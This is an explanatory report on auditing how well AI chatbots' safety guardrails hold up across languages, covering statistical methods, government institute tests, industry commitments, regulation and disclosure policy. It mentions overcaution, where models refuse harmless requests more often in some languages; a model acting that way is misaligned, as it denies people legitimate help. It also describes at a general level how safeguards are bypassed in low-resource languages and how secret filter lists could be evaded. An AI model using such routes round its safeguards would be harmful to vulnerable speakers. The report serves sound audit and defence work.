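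C does best on the worst group's rate, which is the best single measure of whether a system leaves anyone poorly protected. Like the gap, this rate depends on extreme results and so exaggerates chance differences. If a chatbot refused exactly 90% of harmful requests in each of 20 languages, and the auditor sent 100 requests in each, the worst language would typically score about 84% and the best about 95%. The auditor should therefore retest the worst-scoring language with new requests before announcing a failure.

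An audit also needs to calculate all three summaries for harmless requests, because a group can get fewer unsafe answers but more overcautious ones, or the reverse. In one benchmark that Mustafa and Wu describe, Claude was less likely to give unsafe answers in Arabic and Thai than in English, but more likely to be overcautious.

A small audit will miss most gaps, so finding no significant gap does not show that protection is equal. To support a claim of equal protection, the auditor should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, say five points, and then check whether the measured gap, plus or minus its margin of error, stays within that limit. If the measured gap between English and Swahili is two points with a margin of two points either way, the audit supports the claim. If the margin is eight points, the result is inconclusive because the audit was too small.

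## Who can carry out such audits, and what can they require?

Anyone with an account can send a chatbot matched requests in English and Swahili and count the refusals. Few auditors have the access needed to find out why it refuses less often in Swahili, or the power to make the company fix the problem.

| Auditor | What it can usually see | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Everything, including filters, real conversations and unreleased models | Changes to its own products |
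| A hired auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Nothing beyond the contract |
| A government institute | Public products and open models, and closed models mostly by agreement | Usually nothing |
| An election authority | Public products, and any records that national law lets it demand | Changes on election matters, within one country |
| Outside researchers and journalists | Public products | Nothing, but they can publish |

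An AI company can most easily find gaps in its own guardrails, but it also decides which results to publish. A hired auditor is more independent, although the company chooses and pays it. Researchers and journalists have the least access, but their tests embarrassed Microsoft and Google into adding election filters in 2024. Regulators with legal power still need to test carefully. Brazil's electoral court could ban chatbots from ranking candidates, but its staff praised the chatbots' behaviour after outside researchers had found that the chatbots still ranked candidates in most answers.

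### The New Delhi commitments

On 19 February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. One is a promise to publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI. The other is about "strengthening multilingual and contextual evaluations of AI systems", according to the transcript in Digital Watch Observatory's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026). (Vaishnaw introduced two commitments but read out four, three of them versions of this one.) Oberoi (2026), in *India unveils ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments’*, reports that this second commitment covers datasets, benchmarks and expertise for under-represented languages.

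*India's AI Trajectory* (2026), by the consultancy The Asia Group, names 11 signatories: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and four Indian developers, Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. The list may be incomplete, but it does not include xAI, which makes Grok, or the Chinese labs behind DeepSeek and Qwen.

The pledge is voluntary, and Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026) reports that signatories can choose their own tools and evaluation methods. Vaishnaw's announcement did not set a number of languages or a pass mark, or say that the evaluations must cover safety. A company could plausibly keep the promise by testing general knowledge in dozens of languages, without testing how its models respond to harmful requests in any of them.

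There has been little follow-up so far. The Asia Group expected companies to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a scheme begun in the G7 in which companies describe their own practices. At the summit, Anthropic also announced locally relevant evaluations with three Indian organisations, but its September system card still combined the results for harmful requests in seven languages into one figure.

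Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcomed the pledge as a "massive step forward" but warned that it could become a box-ticking exercise. They want evaluators who are independent of the companies, and they want detailed results published regularly, even when companies test themselves.

### The industry's advice on severe risks

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cited the New Delhi commitments in its July 2026 brief on multilingual tests. The brief recommends that companies break down results by language, dialect or script, type of harm and testing method instead of giving a single total, and that they report how often graders disagreed. It also recommends that companies check automated judges separately in each language, and have native speakers with specialist knowledge design and grade the tests.

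This is good advice, but it isn't binding. It covers only AI help with serious cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it doesn't apply to false voting notices or sexual deepfakes.

Nobody can test all of the world's more than 7,000 languages in depth, so the brief suggests dividing them into tiers. High-priority languages would get full testing, others would get basic testing, and low-resource languages would get a minimum level of safety. Tests of deliberate attacks would cover more languages, since an attacker can choose any of them. This approach makes sense for weapons risks, but for harms to a language's own speakers, the tiers could preserve the existing gap, because a language like Hausa might qualify only for the minimum.

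The Forum acknowledges several obstacles. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 languages. Graders have to know both the language and the subject, and few virologists, for example, read Amharic. Export controls may bar foreign experts from seeing the questions, and each extra translator or translation service increases the risk of a leak. Many multilingual tests are also translations of older English ones, which models may already have seen in training.

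Local testers are easier to recruit for less dangerous subjects. The brief describes a challenge organised by Singapore in which more than 350 people from nine Asian countries tested models for bias in regional languages. They got the models to produce more than 1,000 stereotypes.

### Joint tests by government institutes

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports the largest official test of safeguards across languages. Government institutes and offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK took part, but none from the United States. Singapore's institute ran the tests. Japan and the UK helped lead the exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

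The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. Human reviewers then judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning both safe and relevant.

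On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Results in other languages were generally a little worse than in English, but within about 10–15%. The weakest results came from attempts to bypass safeguards. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of these prompts.

Privacy was an exception, with English scoring about 8% below the highest-scoring language for one model and about 14% below it for the other. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on the same type of harm, so a Swahili speaker's protection depended on which model she used.

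The automated judge disagreed with human reviewers most often in Japanese and Telugu, but also in 8.9% of cases in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In one prompt, the user said they had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a professional. The judge accepted this answer as factual and suitably cautious, but the human reviewer thought its tone and detail encouraged the test. In Cantonese, the judge accepted answers that encouraged wrongdoing as long as they gave no detailed steps. It could also be too strict, because it failed to recognise that some personal information is deliberately public.

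The exercise was mainly a trial of methods, and it shows the institutes' limits. Anyone can download the two 2024 models, so the institutes needed no company's cooperation to test them. But the results are weak evidence of how current commercial products with their own filters behave. The institutes ran most tests only once, and most languages had few reviewers. They also called the models A and B in the results, so the public cannot tell which one did worse in Swahili.

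### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring results by language. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines, including Instagram and X, that the European Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess risks relating to elections, fundamental rights and gender-based violence, taking regional and linguistic aspects into account. Every year they must pay for an independent audit and give the auditor access to relevant data and premises.

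Designated platforms must also publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is in each official EU language. Meta therefore must report on Maltese but not on Hausa. The indicators cover the moderation of posts, not a chatbot's refusals, and the Act does not require separate figures for women or for less famous people. A chatbot built into a designated platform, such as Grok on X, comes under the platform's risk assessment. A stand-alone chatbot has these duties only if the Commission designates it too.

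The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including with simulated attacks, and to reduce "systemic" risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints. A voluntary code of practice, which sets out one way to comply, concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation. In many cases it calls for independent outside evaluators. Neither the Act nor the code requires test results to be broken down by language, country or group, although the Commission could choose to run such tests.

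*Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024) proposed requiring developers of the riskiest models to report how capable their models are in the EU's 24 official languages, and how well the safeguards resist attacks in every natural language. The proposal sets no pass mark at first, because experts have not agreed on a benchmark. It rests partly on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibits discrimination based on language. This legal argument is weaker than the practical one, because the Charter mainly binds EU institutions and member states, not private companies. Testing every natural language is unrealistic, but reporting results for each of the 24 official languages would clearly improve on a single score pooled across languages.

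In the United States, the deadline for hiring outside auditors comes from a voluntary accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with the White House in September 2026. *Self-policing, internal checks* (Hindustan Times, 2026) explains that companies set their own safety controls and submit them to internal and independent external review. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the White House announced in December.

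| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum standards for the controls into effect, and try to convene an independent board committee that checks compliance |

The auditors have no set date to finish. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says the controls should stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". It does not mention languages, countries or groups, so an auditor could do everything it describes without testing any requests in Spanish. The companies could easily add such tests to the auditors' contracts. Amazon, whose filter caught almost nothing in Chinese in one test, is not one of the six companies.

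A California law, Senate Bill 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report with each new one. The report must list the languages the model supports, but it doesn't have to state how safe the model is in each. The law mainly addresses catastrophic risk, as do most companies' own safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts 12 companies with such policies and describes thresholds for dangers like biological weapons and cyberattacks.

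| Rule or promise | Binding? | Safety results by language? | Safety results by country or group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Yes, for designated services | Only the accuracy of automated moderation, in official EU languages | No |
| AI Act and code of practice | The Act is, the code is voluntary | No | No |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Yes | No, only a list of supported languages | No |
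| White House accord | No | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| New Delhi commitments | No | Promises evaluations, with no set format for results | Promises evaluations across countries, but not by fame or gender |

### Terms of service and secret filters

AI companies' terms of service generally forbid users from bypassing safeguards. A researcher who sends hundreds of harmful requests in Swahili to see which ones succeed can look like an attacker and may lose her account. Bhatia and colleagues want companies to protect good-faith research and stop threatening independent researchers with legal action. Many software companies already give this protection to people who look for security flaws. Some AI companies offer researchers special access instead, but they choose who gets it.

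Companies can reasonably object that a real attacker could claim to be a researcher. They could limit the protection to people who register a project in advance, avoid harming anyone and report what they find. An independent body should handle registration, since otherwise the companies would again be choosing who audits them.

Filters are harder to study from outside. For example, outsiders could not tell why Copilot's election filter blocked so much less in German than in Polish. If the filter relied on a list of terms, Microsoft had some reason to keep the list secret, because people could use it to avoid the filter. But an auditor could inspect the list in confidence and publish only the error rate in each language. The Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request internal data from designated platforms, though a platform can ask for changes to a request that would expose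 confidential information or weaken its security.

### The cost of native experts

Running the requests is cheap. Kanepajs and colleagues sent five models 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in each of 24 languages, and using the models cost $134.54 in total. They saved money by using Google Translate and an automated judge. When they checked 19 harmful requests that models had accepted in Latvian, they found that two had become harmless in translation. Native speakers would have cost more but would have caught such errors.

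Institutes can share this work. In the joint test, each institute reviewed one to three languages, and Canada's reviewed Cantonese. Companies can also work with people who already know the subject. Bhatia and colleagues describe a health test called Samiksha, which Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, built with Indian community health workers. The workers knew which terms people used and how long they wanted answers to be. Election officials or local journalists could do the same for voting questions, but companies would have to pay them and keep them involved. Bhatia and colleagues say that companies often consult outside experts only sporadically and as an afterthought.

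### When to publish a gap

Attackers can learn from a published audit which language to use. The usual answer, borrowed from computer security, is to tell the company in confidence and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days. The auditor can then publish the failure rate without the requests that got past the guardrails. Kanepajs and colleagues likewise released their code but not their translated prompts.

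Waiting ninety days to publish a finding can be too long before an election. If an auditor discovers six weeks before a vote that a chatbot writes false voting notices in Hausa, the public would hear about it only after the vote. A deadline of a week or two would be more sensible, with a warning to the election authority at the same time as the company. Publishing how often the chatbot writes such notices would also reveal little to anyone who wants to deceive Hausa speakers, because they can try the chatbot themselves.

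The danger is greater with weapons, where an attacker may not care which language works and a published table would save a long search. The auditor should then give the results by language to the company and a regulator, and publish them only after a fix. The Forum advises reporting by language while protecting sensitive information, which leaves this choice open. Secrecy also does harm if the company does nothing, because attackers can find the gap with free translation software while customers still assume that the safeguards work. An auditor should therefore agree on a final publication date before testing begins, and allow a delay only if the company shows that a repair is under way.
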